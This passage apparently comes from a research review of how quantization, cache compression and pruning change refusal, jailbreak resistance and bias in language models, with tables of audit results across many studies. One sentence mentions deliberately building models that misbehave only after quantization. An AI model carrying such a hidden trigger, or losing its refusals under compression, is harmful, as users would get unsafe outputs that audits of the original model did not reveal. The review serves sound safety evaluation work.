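| 4 | Qwen2.5-7B 90.3%, Mistral-7B 15.2%, Mixtral-8x7B 10.2%, Llama-3.1-8B 0.8% |
| 3 | DeepSeek-7B 51.6%, Phi-3.5-mini 43.8%, Yi-1.5-9B 19.9%, Llama-3.1-8B 1.7%, Gemma-2-9B 0.8% |
| 2 | Qwen2.5-72B 98.4%, Mixtral-8x7B 93.1%, Gemma-2-9B 91.8%, Llama-3.1-8B 58.1%, Mistral-Small-24B 46.2% |

The largest numbers are weak evidence about refusal in particular. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity was already 1,803 times its normal value at 6 bits, and its score on a test of following instructions had fallen from 69.5% to 16.8%. A model in that state no longer works properly, and the judge may have counted some meaningless replies as compliance. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B could no longer tell safe prompts from unsafe ones. It answered over half of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused, and it refused 85% of safe prompts, up from 2%.

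Mistral-7B gives better evidence of a loss specific to refusal. At 4 bits its perplexity rose by only 3%, but it lost 15.2% of its refusals. This figure leaves out new refusals, so the net loss could be smaller. Kaya's 8-bit builds show how often labels can change in both directions without changing the overall rate. But label noise is probably a smaller problem with the plain harmful requests used here, since rounding Qwen2.5-7B's cache to evenly spaced 8-bit values removed only 0.2% of its refusals.

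Even an 8-bit floating-point format can weaken refusal if it uses too many of its bits for range instead of precision. In vLLM, a widely used serving program, Qwen2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with an 8-bit format that has two precision bits, and 7.1% with one that has three.

Xu and colleagues trace the differences between models to how the quantizer chooses its step size. A key or value has many entries, called channels, and a few of them range much more widely than the rest. If the whole layer shares one step size, the widest channel determines it. For example, a 3-bit format would divide a range of 70 into seven steps of 10. A channel whose values span only 5 would then be left with one or two distinct values, losing most of any information it carried about refusing. If each channel had its own step size, the narrow channel's would be about 0.7.

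To see whether this was happening, the researchers rounded the most sensitive layer in each model both ways and computed

reduction = 1 − (refusals lost with a step per channel) / (refusals lost with one step per layer)

A value near 100% means that refusal relied on narrow channels, which had lost precision by sharing a step with wide ones. Gemma-2-9B scored 100% and DeepSeek-7B 87.5%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.5% and Yi-1.5-9B 50.0%, so separate steps restored only about half of their lost refusals. Xu and colleagues also describe a case in which refusal relies on the wide channels and finer steps should not help, but none of the eleven models scored below 50%. Llama-3.1-8B fits the theory poorly. It scored 70%, but in one test it lost more refusals than before when groups of 64 channels shared a step.

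The location of the damage also varied by model. Rounding the cache of Qwen2.5-7B's first layer to 3 bits removed 68.8% of its refusals. In Yi-1.5-9B, rounding the cache of any one of 33 layers, out of 48, removed more than 10%. Rounding the keys alone caused at least three quarters of the damage in eight of nine models, which suggests that the models failed mainly by attending to the wrong parts of the text. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, by the same researchers, attributes the difference between concentrated and spread-out refusal to developers' post-training methods, not to the architecture.

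These experiments show that a model can lose refusals even when its safety update is intact. Weight quantization may work through a different mechanism, because rounding the cache disturbs different numbers, often more severely.

### Which refusals are easiest to flip

Kaya's 8-bit builds changed many individual labels without changing the overall rate. Decision-margin theories explain which labels change. The margin is the gap between the model's scores for two options, such as refusing and complying. If quantization adds random noise to that gap, a decision with a small margin is much more likely to flip than one with a large margin.

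Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested the idea on reward models, which score replies so that a program can choose the better one. If m is the margin at 16 bits and σ is the standard deviation of the change that quantization makes to it, the predicted probability of a flip is

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin of half a σ gives a 31% chance of flipping, and a margin of two σ gives 2.3%. In 30 combinations of model and quantizer, at least 89% of flips had margins below two σ. The formula overestimated the total number of flips in all 30, typically by 20% to 45%.

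The formula worked less well for chat models used as judges. For one 3-billion-parameter model, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. Kaya describes a similar result on refusal from Razan and Shivam (2026), who compared real 4-bit errors with random weight noise. The noise model predicted too few flips in the first token of the reply, but the refusals that broke were those that started with the smallest margins.

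Studies of decisions other than refusal also find that quantization is more likely to change uncertain answers. In *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 quantized models on questions about social bias and found that uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones. They also altered the models' uncertainty through preference training and interpret the result as evidence that uncertainty causes the changes. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports that for one decision model, questions on which it was less than 70% confident made up 16% of the test but accounted for 90% of the changed answers in a Q4_K_M build and all of those in an 8-bit build.

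Margins do not reveal which way the overall rate will move. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 altered copies of 19 models, made by quantization, pruning, layer removal, Gaussian noise and other methods, and counted how often the most likely next token changed. For small disturbances,

flip rate ≈ ½ × (density of margins at zero) × (average change in margin)

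The ½ is there because only a change towards the boundary can flip a decision. Among closely contested tokens, the typical copy pushed the margin towards the boundary 50.4% of the time, very close to the 50% expected by chance. On ordinary text, compression therefore behaves much like random noise.

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) reached a different conclusion. According to Kaya, their study of sixteen models found that quantization shrinks margins instead of adding random noise, and affects some kinds of decision more than others. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes the proposed shrinkage as roughly linear. If every margin shrank by the same proportion, no decision would change, because each margin would keep its sign. But shrinkage leaves more decisions close enough to the boundary for noise to flip them. Shewale and colleagues also found shrinkage with some quantizers, but allowing for it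 did not improve their predictions of which decisions would flip.

Neither symmetrical noise nor uniform shrinkage would produce Kaya's net shifts, which require many margins to move the same way. One formula can accommodate all three effects:

new margin = (1 − c) × old margin + b + noise

Here c is the shrinkage, b is a change shared by all the prompts, and the noise differs from prompt to prompt. The noise changes individual labels in both directions, while b moves the overall rate. Refusal is probably subject to a shared change, because refusals of many harmful requests appear to rely on the same few directions in the activations. If so, each build's rounding error would give it a different b, positive or negative. Nobody has yet fitted the formula to refusals, so it's a way to reconcile the results, not an established model.

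Random noise can also lower a rate that starts out very high. When Shewale and colleagues quantized a reward model that was right 87.5% of the time, 265 correct decisions became wrong and 101 wrong ones became correct. Wrong decisions were more likely to flip (27%, against 10% of correct ones), but there were seven times as many correct ones. A chat model that refuses nearly every plain harmful request could likewise lose refusals overall even if quantization did not favour compliance. This effect cannot explain Kaya's shift in Qwen2.5-3B, since random errors of the same size left the average nearly unchanged on the same prompts.

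Kaya cites two earlier studies of random noise that give different impressions of how robust refusal is. Peng and colleagues (2024) found that a model's average safety survives random weight changes up to a certain size, while Shahani and colleagues (2025) found that adding noise to the activations erodes it. Neither study matched the noise to the error of a real quantizer. The average over many random changes can also stay level while individual changes raise or lower refusal, as Kaya's six draws did in Llama-3.2-3B.

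### What is left of the erasure hypothesis

Kaya's controls don't rule out erasure in Qwen2.5-3B, because the results are roughly what erasure would produce. If rounding had removed part of the safety update, the rounding error would contain that part with its sign reversed. Adding the error would then weaken refusal, subtracting it would strengthen refusal, and shuffling it would do neither on average.

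The comparison between formats is harder to explain as erasure. MXFP4's errors were about a quarter larger than the default build's, so it should have removed at least as much of the update, but it left Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start behaviour unchanged. In Llama-3.2-3B the main shift was towards refusal, the opposite of what erasure predicts. If the safety update were as small as a typical DPO update, most weights would stay in the same bucket even at 8 bits, so a literal version of the hypothesis would predict lost refusals there too. None of Kaya's 8-bit builds showed a significant shift after correction. However, the developers of these models may have taught refusal with larger updates, in which case the 8-bit result is weaker evidence against the hypothesis.

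A direct test would measure how much of the safety update survives rounding, as Masud and Shefa did for the panda preference. On Qwen2.5-3B, this would show whether the model refuses less partly because rounding erased some of the update. The test would need checkpoints from before and after safety training, or at least the base model.

It's also unclear how far these results apply to larger models. The matched-error experiments stop at 7 billion parameters, and those on refusal stop at 4 billion. In the reward models that Shewale and colleagues tested, the share of decisions with margins below two σ fell from 24.9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 7.0% at 8 billion, and the share that NF4 flipped fell from 6.8% to 1.2%. If refusal follows the same trend, the same 4-bit format should affect refusal less in larger models. Jailbreak prompts may weaken the trend, since people write them to bring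 a model close to complying.

The cache experiments suggest that size offers only limited protection against losing refusals. At 4 bits, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small kept its refusals, while the 7-billion-parameter Mistral lost 15.2%. But a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model still lost nearly all of its refusals at 2 bits.

In large models, as in small ones, different quantization methods tend to do the most damage on the same texts. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 3-bit and 4-bit methods on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and found an average correlation of 0.82 between the damage done by different methods. Developers of large models may therefore be able to identify in advance which prompts are most at risk, but they would still have to test a particular build to learn whether it will refuse more or fewer of them.

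## Audits of refusal in quantized models

An audit compares a finished build with its original, without trying to isolate what caused any difference. In audits of refusal at about 4 bits per weight, some builds refuse as often as their originals, a few refuse more, and others have lost nearly half of their refusals. The worst losses come from one project that ran its AWQ and GPTQ builds in different software from the originals, so compression may not have caused all of them.

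### Losses that text quality did not reveal

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether good writing is enough to show that a compressed model is still safe. The study covers 51 versions of six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion parameters. Forty are GGUF files, from the 16-bit or 8-bit baselines down to 2 bits, and eleven are 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds.

Kadadekar looked for builds whose refusal rate had dropped by at least 10 points while their BERTScore, a measure of how closely replies match reference texts in meaning, had dropped by no more than 2. Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds met both criteria, and their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points. The other four, all Qwen2.5 models, also refused less often. Only two GGUF builds met both criteria, one at 2 bits and one at 3.

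No quality measure consistently predicted safety. Kadadekar examined 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, and in every pairing the two moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others.

Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), a longer report from the project behind the study, uses the same data and shows that the losses of 12 to 68 points come from a keyword search. The search looks for about 15 stock phrases and misses hedged refusals and contractions such as "I can't". A judge model, Gemma 3 12B, also labelled the replies, and its labels give quite different refusal rates.

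| Build | Keyword search, original | Keyword search, compressed | Judge, original | Judge, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | 93.6% | 31.8% | 100% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | 93.6% | 25.5% | 100% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 2-bit GGUF | 93.6% | 36.8% | 100% | 97.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | 76.4% | 53.6% | 100% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 76.4% | 55.5% | 100% | 78.2% |
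| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AWQ | 84.1% | 59.5% | 91.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPTQ | 84.1% | 36.4% | 91.8% | 62.3% |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | 58.6% | 3.2% | 70.0% | 41.9% |

The AWQ and GPTQ builds in this table still had large losses by the judge's labels, from 16 to 44 points. Kadadekar's summary gives a maximum judge-scored loss of 56.8 points for AWQ, more than any AWQ build here lost, so either a 7-billion-parameter model lost more or the two documents calculate the figure differently.

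The refusal rate measured by the judge hardly changed in the Q4_K_M builds of the six models. The largest change was in Phi-2, which refused 2.73 percentage points more often. The largest drop was 1.3 points, in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### What the internal probes could detect

Kadadekar also compared the refusal direction in the AWQ and GPTQ builds with the original direction. Their cosine similarity stayed above 0.97 in every build, including those that had lost most of their refusals. This agrees with Chhabra and Khalili's earlier finding that the direction survives quantization. However, the direction may no longer work normally, because cosine similarity compares only orientation. Harmful and harmless prompts could have moved closer together along an unchanged direction.

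Kadadekar also tested whether quantization rounds the weights that matter for refusal more coarsely than others. In each layer examined, Kadadekar picked the 5% of neurons whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, but the extra error did not predict which builds would fail.

That null result is weaker than it sounds, because all eleven builds had lost refusals and the comparison was between those that still wrote well and those that did not. A better test would compare these builds with ones that had kept their refusals, such as the Q4_K_M files, but those are in GGUF format, which the probes did not cover.

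The wording of refusals tracked the losses more closely. Builds that refused less also began their remaining refusals in more varied ways, with a correlation of −0.78 between the growth in unique openings and the change in refusal rate. Kadadekar combined four measures of wording into a screening score that flagged all ten of the worst builds and cleared 23 of 45. But Kadadekar set the weights and thresholds using those same builds, so the score may do worse on others. A keyword search also misses more refusals when their wording is more varied, which would produce some of the correlation between wording and refusal rate even if the model declined as often as before.

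### Smaller and mixed changes

Prasad and Pal (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion with some of the same formats in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They tested 16-bit, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ versions of nine chat models from six families, each at six settings of sampling temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. Six judge models assessed about 322,000 replies.

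At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clearest loss of safety was in SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model before quantization, where attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. The combined effect of quantization and a high temperature was usually no larger than the sum of their separate effects.

*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. AWQ and QUIK round each weight separately, though QUIK leaves some important weights unrounded. QuIP# and AQLM are vector methods, which round several weights together to the nearest entry in a shared list. The prompts were 1,067 questions that a model would likely decline, and another model, Gemma 2 27B, judged whether each reply was safe.

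| Version | Llama 3.1 8B, safe replies | Mistral 7B, safe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.3% | 70.1% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0% | 77.9% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. According to Kaya, the study eventually covered 66 quantized variants and found that no method was consistently safest.

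A Llama model with its refusal direction removed gives a reference point for judging these losses. Kharinaev and colleagues found that 63.3% of its replies were still safe, so removing the direction lowered the score by about 30 points. The 8.6-point drop from 4-bit QuIP# is a little under a third of that.

*Quantization Breaks the Format* (2026), by June Young Park, Seongwan Kim and Jaeho Lee, examines the chat format of models that run on phones and laptops. Kaya reports that the three researchers wrote the start of a compliant reply into the model's own turn in GGUF builds, and that most failures at 2 bits were in the smallest models. As with Kaya's forced-start test, the results may not predict how often a build refuses ordinary harmful requests.

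### Bias, and the loss of "unknown" answers

Audits of social bias test a different safety behaviour, which resembles refusal because the model has to hold back an answer. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, used 12,148 multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a bias benchmark. In each question, a short text mentions people from two social groups but does not contain enough information to answer, so the correct choice is always "unknown". The other two choices are a stereotyped answer and its opposite.

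One study tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral 7B and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3.5-mini at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits, asking every question five times. It then took the questions to which the 16-bit model never gave the stereotyped answer and counted how many got that answer at least once after quantization.

| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |
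| Mistral 7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |

This count can only go up, because it starts from questions that the 16-bit model gave no stereotyped answers to. Some stereotyped answers would appear by chance if the same model answered again, though the 8-bit figures suggest that chance accounts for less than one point. The increases at 4 bits are larger than that, and most of the damage appears between 4 and 3 bits.

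Compression seems to have made the models less likely to answer "unknown", without adding a preference for stereotypes. Rath and Maliakkal conclude instead that it makes models fall back on stereotypes from pre-training, which would be a form of erasure, but guessing is a simpler explanation for their averages. From 16 to 3 bits, "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%, and stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. Answers opposite to the stereotype, the only other choice, must then have risen from 6.1% to 12.7%. The lost "unknown" answers therefore split almost equally between the other two choices, as they would if the models were guessing. On questions where the 16-bit model had nearly always chosen the stereotype, the 3-bit models chose it less often.

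Other bias studies mostly fit this reading. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that quantized models gave more stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions. But in tests that paired a stereotyped sentence with its opposite, quantization moved the models' preference closer to 50%, making them less certain. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) found that 11.4% of changes in bias scores were statistically significant after correction, and these were as likely to be decreases as increases.

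Whether quantization weakens a model's safeguards may also depend on the type of question. *QuantiBias* (2026) reports that a Qwen model endorsed stereotypes in 4.2% of cases at 5.2 bits per weight and 7.8% at 1.1 bits, while its safeguards showed no change on short-answer tests.

Perplexity was a poor warning of these changes in Mistral. It rose by only 2.8% at 4 bits, while the model gave stereotyped answers to 5.6% of the questions it had previously answered without bias. Rath and Maliakkal state in their abstract that perplexity rose by under 3% at 4 bits in all three models, but their table shows increases of 4.0% for Qwen and 10.5% for Phi. An ordinary quality check would have revealed a problem in Phi, at least.

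### The audits side by side

| Study | Models | Formats and bits | Prompts | Judge | Change after quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | 6 models, 1.2–7.6B | GGUF, 2–8 bits; AWQ and GPTQ, 4 bits | Harmful requests, up to 220 replies per build | Keyword search; Gemma 3 12B | Q4_K_M: at most 2.7 points in either direction. AWQ and GPTQ: 16–44 points fewer refusals in four small models (judge) |
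| Prasad and Pal | 9 models, six families | GPTQ, 8 bits; AWQ, 4 bits | About 2,000 replies per configuration | Six models | 4-bit: attack success no higher in 7 of 9; up 17.5 points in SmolLM3-3B |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | AWQ and QUIK, 4 bits; QuIP#, 4 and 2 bits; AQLM, 2 bits | 1,067 harmful questions | Gemma 2 27B; people for some builds | Safe replies: from +0.2 to −8.6 points at 4 bits, and from −4.0 to −14.7 at 2 bits |
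| Rath and Maliakkal | 3 models, 3.8–7B | Group-wise rounding, 3–8 bits | 12,148 ambiguous bias questions, asked five times | Automatic answer matching | Stereotyped answers up 6.7 points at 3 bits |

Kadadekar's study and Kaya's both include Llama-3.2-3B. Neither found a significant change at Q4_K_M, but their results for AWQ and GPTQ conflict. In Kadadekar's study, the refusal rate fell by about 22 points in both the AWQ and GPTQ builds, by the judge's labels. In Kaya's, the AWQ build complied with jailbreak prompts about as often as the original model, and the GPTQ build complied less often.

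Both studies quantized the same model to 4 bits, so model size, safety training and nominal bit width cannot explain the contradiction. The prompts differed: Kaya used jailbreaks, while Kadadekar's set included plain harmful requests. The quantized models also had different group sizes (64 in Kaya's and 128 in Kadadekar's), were made with different quantization programs and ran in different software.

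### Differences between builds

The biggest problem with Kadadekar's comparison is that the versions did not all run in the same software. Banterhearts' report states that the GGUF files ran in Ollama, a program for running models locally, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in Transformers, a programming library. The report counts the uncompressed baselines among the GGUF files, and none of the 51 versions is a 16-bit original running in Transformers. Every AWQ and GPTQ loss therefore combines the effect of compression with any effect of the change in software.

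Chat models are trained with special markers around each message, and software that adds these markers differently may weaken refusals without changing the weights. The project used the same prompt templates for all formats, which reduces this risk but does not rule it out.

One result suggests that something besides compression changed. Llama-3.2-1B's GPTQ build scored 8.5 points higher than the original on BERTScore and 27.3 points higher on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text. It would be surprising if rounding to 4 bits made a small model write so much better. A difference in how the two programs formatted prompts or ended replies would explain the gains more easily. Banterhearts attributes them to the build answering harmful requests that the original had refused, but the quality scores come from separate tests.

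Kaya's study avoids the problem by comparing each llama.cpp or MLX build with a 16-bit copy run in the same program. It also sent both programs the same tokens, and the two 16-bit copies did not differ significantly. Running the 16-bit originals in Transformers would show how much of the loss Kadadekar reported is due to compression.

Some quantized builds are broken. Kaya's GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B lost 9.3 nats per token, compared with 0.08 for AWQ. Storing some layers at 6 bits didn't help, and Kaya excluded the build. In Kadadekar's study, the AWQ conversion of Phi-2 failed outright, and both 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost text quality along with refusals. Quality tests catch failures like these, but an audit that includes broken builds in its average will exaggerate the harm done by a working build. Someone can also deliberately build a model that misbehaves only once it is quantized,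 but that is not evidence about ordinary compression.

Calibration data is another plausible cause. If the calibration text for AWQ and GPTQ contains few refusals, these methods could preserve fluency but weaken refusal. Kadadekar's results fit this idea, since the calibrated formats did much worse than the k-quants. However, most of Prasad and Pal's AWQ builds were no less safe than their originals, and Kharinaev and colleagues' two models lost only 3.6 and 1.7 points under AWQ. Using calibration data is therefore not enough to cause a large loss. The choice of calibration text might still matter, but none of these audits varied only the text.

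Bit width matters most below 4 bits. In that range, Kharinaev and colleagues found that Mistral lost up to 14.7 points, and Rath and Maliakkal found that their models answered "unknown" much less often. At 4 bits, the quantization method can matter more than the bit width. For Llama 3.1 8B, 2-bit AQLM was safer than 4-bit QuIP#. In Kadadekar's tests of Llama-3.2-1B, the judge labeled 97.7% of replies from the 2-bit GGUF build as refusals, compared with 55.7% from the 4-bit GPTQ build.

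### Differences between models

Small models are probably more fragile. *MOMAT* (2026) tested a 7-billion and a 13-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. On two sets of harmful requests, attack success rose by 4.4 and 3.0 points in the smaller model and fell by 0.7 and 2.0 points in the larger one. These differences are small, and other audits show no steady trend with size. In Kadadekar's study, by the judge's labels, Phi-2 (2.8 billion parameters) lost more refusals under GPTQ than Llama (3.2 billion), but about as many as Qwen (1.5 billion).

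The original refusal rate doesn't reliably predict the loss either. The result for SmolLM3-3B, which was weakly aligned before quantization, suggests that poorly aligned models lose the most. But Phi-2 had the lowest judge-scored refusal rate of Kadadekar's six models, at 70.0%, and its 2-bit GGUF build refused 79.1% of the time. Llama-3.2-1B, which refused everything before quantization, lost the most under GPTQ. Strongly aligned models have more refusals to lose, although weakly aligned ones probably make more borderline decisions.

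### Differences in measurement

Scoring methods can show large losses in refusal that are not real. Before further compression, the keyword search found refusals in 23.6% of Mistral 7B's replies and the judge found them in 91.3%, because Mistral often declines in hedged language, which the keyword search misses. Two of Kadadekar's seven flagged builds are Mistral, so their losses of 16 and 12 points may partly reflect a change in wording. For Llama-3.2-1B at 2 bits, the loss is 57 points by keyword search and 2 points by the judge.

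Judge error cannot explain all of the refusal losses Kadadekar measured. For Llama-3.2-3B, the keyword search and the judge gave estimates within a point of each other for how much refusal AWQ and GPTQ removed. Claude Sonnet 4 also relabelled 11,470 items from the safety tests, and its labels matched the first judge's on 91.1% of the plain harmful requests.

Garbled replies cause a different error in audits that count every reply as either safe or unsafe. When five linguists labelled replies from the Llama model tested by Kharinaev and colleagues, the share of safe replies was 11.8 percentage points lower for the 2-bit QuIP# version than for the original. Unsafe replies accounted for 6.1 points of this drop and nonsense or repetition for 5.6. Such an audit could nearly double the apparent harm by counting the garbled replies as unsafe, or hide part of the damage by counting them as safe.

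Multiple-choice safety tests can completely miss a model's loss of refusal behavior. On SafetyBench, which tests knowledge of safety, the Llama model with its refusal direction removed scored 73.9%, the same as the original. Some older audits relied on such tests, so their reassuring results are weak evidence that a model would refuse a harmful request.

Individual refusal labels are also unstable. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen gave four models 876 harmful prompts under 20 sampling configurations, and 18% to 28% of the prompts got a refusal in some configurations and compliance in others. In an example from *Q-resafe* (2025), lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 bypassed a refusal. Prasad and Pal's measure of how often decisions flipped reached 53.0% at the highest temperature, even where the average attack success rate had barely changed.

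This instability could explain disagreements of a few points. If labels changed on 18% of prompts, as in Kaya's forced-start test of Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest detectable shift under Zhuang and colleagues' formula would be 3.6 points for 1,067 prompts and 8.0 points for 220. At that rate, the 1.7-point loss in Kharinaev and colleagues' AWQ build of Mistral could easily be noise, but a loss of 22 or 44 points could not.

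Some apparent gains in safety may come from over-refusal, as in Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B. In Kaya's 4-bit Qwen3-4B, by contrast, the refusal rate for harmless requests written like jailbreaks fell by 8.6 points. Kadadekar's tests include no harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they cannot show whether Phi-2's extra refusals at low precision reflect better judgement. A lower attack success rate in Prasad and Pal's models is equally ambiguous without a measure of over-refusal.

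Of these causes, the software mismatch and the keyword scoring seem most likely to explain why Kadadekar's losses are so much larger than anyone else's. The remaining disagreements are mostly under ten points and sometimes differ in sign. Kaya's matched-error tests showed that differences in rounding error between individual builds could produce that pattern, and sampling noise would add to it.

### Models above 10 billion parameters

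The clearest evidence on refusal in larger models comes from two 13-billion-parameter models. One is the model in *MOMAT*, whose attack success rate hardly changed. The other is Vicuna 13B, which resisted complex jailbreaks better after AWQ and GPTQ quantization, according to a 2024 study by Belkhiter and colleagues that Kharinaev and colleagues cite. Without a test of harmless requests, that extra resistance could again be over-refusal.

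Kharinaev and colleagues' review also lists studies of Llama 2 70B and Qwen 72B, but these used multiple-choice questions about truthfulness, bias and robustness to altered text. They did not measure whether the models refused harmful requests.

More recent work on larger models has concentrated on bias. *Quantization Amplifies Determinism, Not Bias* (2026) found no increase in stereotyping at 8, 14 or 32 billion parameters, although some of its tests could have detected only large effects. Quantization still had a systematic effect on the larger models' style, raising their use of em dashes by 19% at 14 billion parameters and 12% at 32 billion, while the smallest model showed no significant change. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, also describes tests of bias, on models of up to 31 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues measured refusal in models of up to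 72 billion parameters, but they compressed the key-value cache and left the weights at 16 bits.

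## Refusal after pruning

Pruning often harms refusal more than quantization does, as expected, since setting weights to zero changes them much more than rounding them to 4 bits. But the results vary by model as much as they do for quantization, and a few studies report that models refuse more harmful requests after pruning.

### What a removed weight takes with it

Let W₀ be a weight matrix before safety training and Δ the safety update. Pruning multiplies each entry of the trained matrix by a mask M, which is 1 for a weight that stays and 0 for one that goes:

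M ⊙ (W₀ + Δ) = M ⊙ W₀ + M ⊙ Δ

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The same mask applies to both terms, so a removed weight loses its pre-trained value and its safety change together. Rounding, by contrast, keeps every weight to within about half a step. If pruning removes a share s of the weights, and the choice has nothing to do with the update, the share of the update left along its own direction is

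⟨M ⊙ Δ, Δ⟩ / ⟨Δ, Δ⟩ ≈ 1 − s

Pruning half the weights therefore removes about half the update, but it also damages everything else. For normally distributed weights, the half with the smallest magnitudes holds about 7% of the squared norm, so removing it changes the matrix by √0.07, or about 27% of its norm, compared with about 9% for 4-bit rounding. Removing a random half would change the matrix by 71%. Wanda's change falls between those of these two pruning methods, because it removes some larger weights whose inputs are small.

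The figure of one half assumes a fixed mask, but the update also moves some weights across the cutoff. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, magnitude pruning at 50% removes everything smaller than about 0.0135. A weight of 0.01348 would be removed, but if safety training raises it by 0.00003, it stays, and its value after pruning is about 0.0135 instead of 0. Averaged over a matrix, these rare jumps make up for most of the lost changes. If the models from before and after safety training were pruned separately, the difference between them would still contain about 93% of the update along its own direction, plus noise about as large as 4-bit rounding adds. Masud and Shefa measured rounding in this way and found that over 99% of the update survived. So magnitude pruning doesn't selectively erase a small safety update either. The greater danger is probably damage to the pre-trained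 weights that the update depends on.

### Pruning and quantization on the same models

Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Compressed Trust*, compared quantization and pruning on three 13-billion-parameter models: Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna. They pruned in a 2:4 pattern, which zeroes two of every four neighbouring weights so that graphics cards can skip them. They used magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT, the last of which adjusts the remaining weights to offset each removal. The calibration data was 128 samples of ordinary web text.

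The models were scored from 0 to 100 on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy and fairness. Pruning and 8-bit quantization both halved the model's size, but pruning lowered at least three of the scores by more than 5 points, while quantization lowered every score by less than 3. At 4 bits, none of the quantized chat model's scores fell by as much as 5 points, and some rose by more than 5. With GPTQ, for example, its ethics score rose from 54 to 76. Quantization caused large losses only at 3 bits, where GPTQ lowered the toxicity score by about 50 points and the model answered 80% of the toxicity prompts, compared with 10% to 60% at higher precision.

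Less than half of this benchmark tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, and it counts any reply outside the expected set of answers as a refusal. Its results are good evidence that 2:4 pruning disturbs a model's behaviour more than 8-bit rounding does, but weaker evidence about refusal.

Newer models don't show the same clear ranking. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, again with web text as the default calibration data for pruning. The table gives each compressed model's scores as a percentage of the original's.

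| Method | Llama, safety | Llama, reasoning | Qwen, safety | Qwen, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% | 101 | 40 | 77 | 79 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 101 | 48 | 78 | 76 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 96 | 31 | 89 | 51 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 99 | 30 | 92 | 47 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 98 | 87 | 93 | 95 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 84 | 81 | 87 | 99 |

After pruning, Llama lost more than half of its reasoning score but almost none of its safety score. Qwen lost nearly a quarter of its safety score at 50% pruning, though it kept most of its reasoning score. Across 17 combinations of model and method, the safety score had almost no correlation with how much ability the model kept (rank correlation −0.04).

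In another odd Qwen result, 2:4 pruning damaged reasoning more than ordinary 50% pruning did, yet the 2:4 models scored as safer. Both methods remove the same number of weights, but the 2:4 pattern allows less choice of which ones to remove. Perhaps a badly damaged model gives fewer usable answers to harmful requests. The scoring could also be responsible. The safety score averages resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of plain harmful requests and willingness to answer harmless requests that look dangerous, so a gain on one can offset a loss on another. The automatic judge also agreed with human labels on only 61.5% of jailbreak replies. It misclassified some refusals in unusual spelling as harmful and some harmful answers in unusual formats as safe.

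### When a pruned model looks safer

The best-known report of refusal increasing after pruning is *Pruning for Protection* (Hasan, Rugina and Wang, 2024). Hasan and colleagues used Wanda to remove 10%, 20% or 30% of the attention-layer weights from three 7-billion-parameter models. They tested the models on 2,250 prompts, made by putting 225 harmful tasks into ten jailbreak templates. Llama-2 Chat refused more often as pruning increased to 20%, with an average gain of 8.5% across five categories of harm, but less often at 30%. Vicuna 1.3 improved moderately, and Mistral Instruct v0.2, which refused least to begin with, hardly changed.

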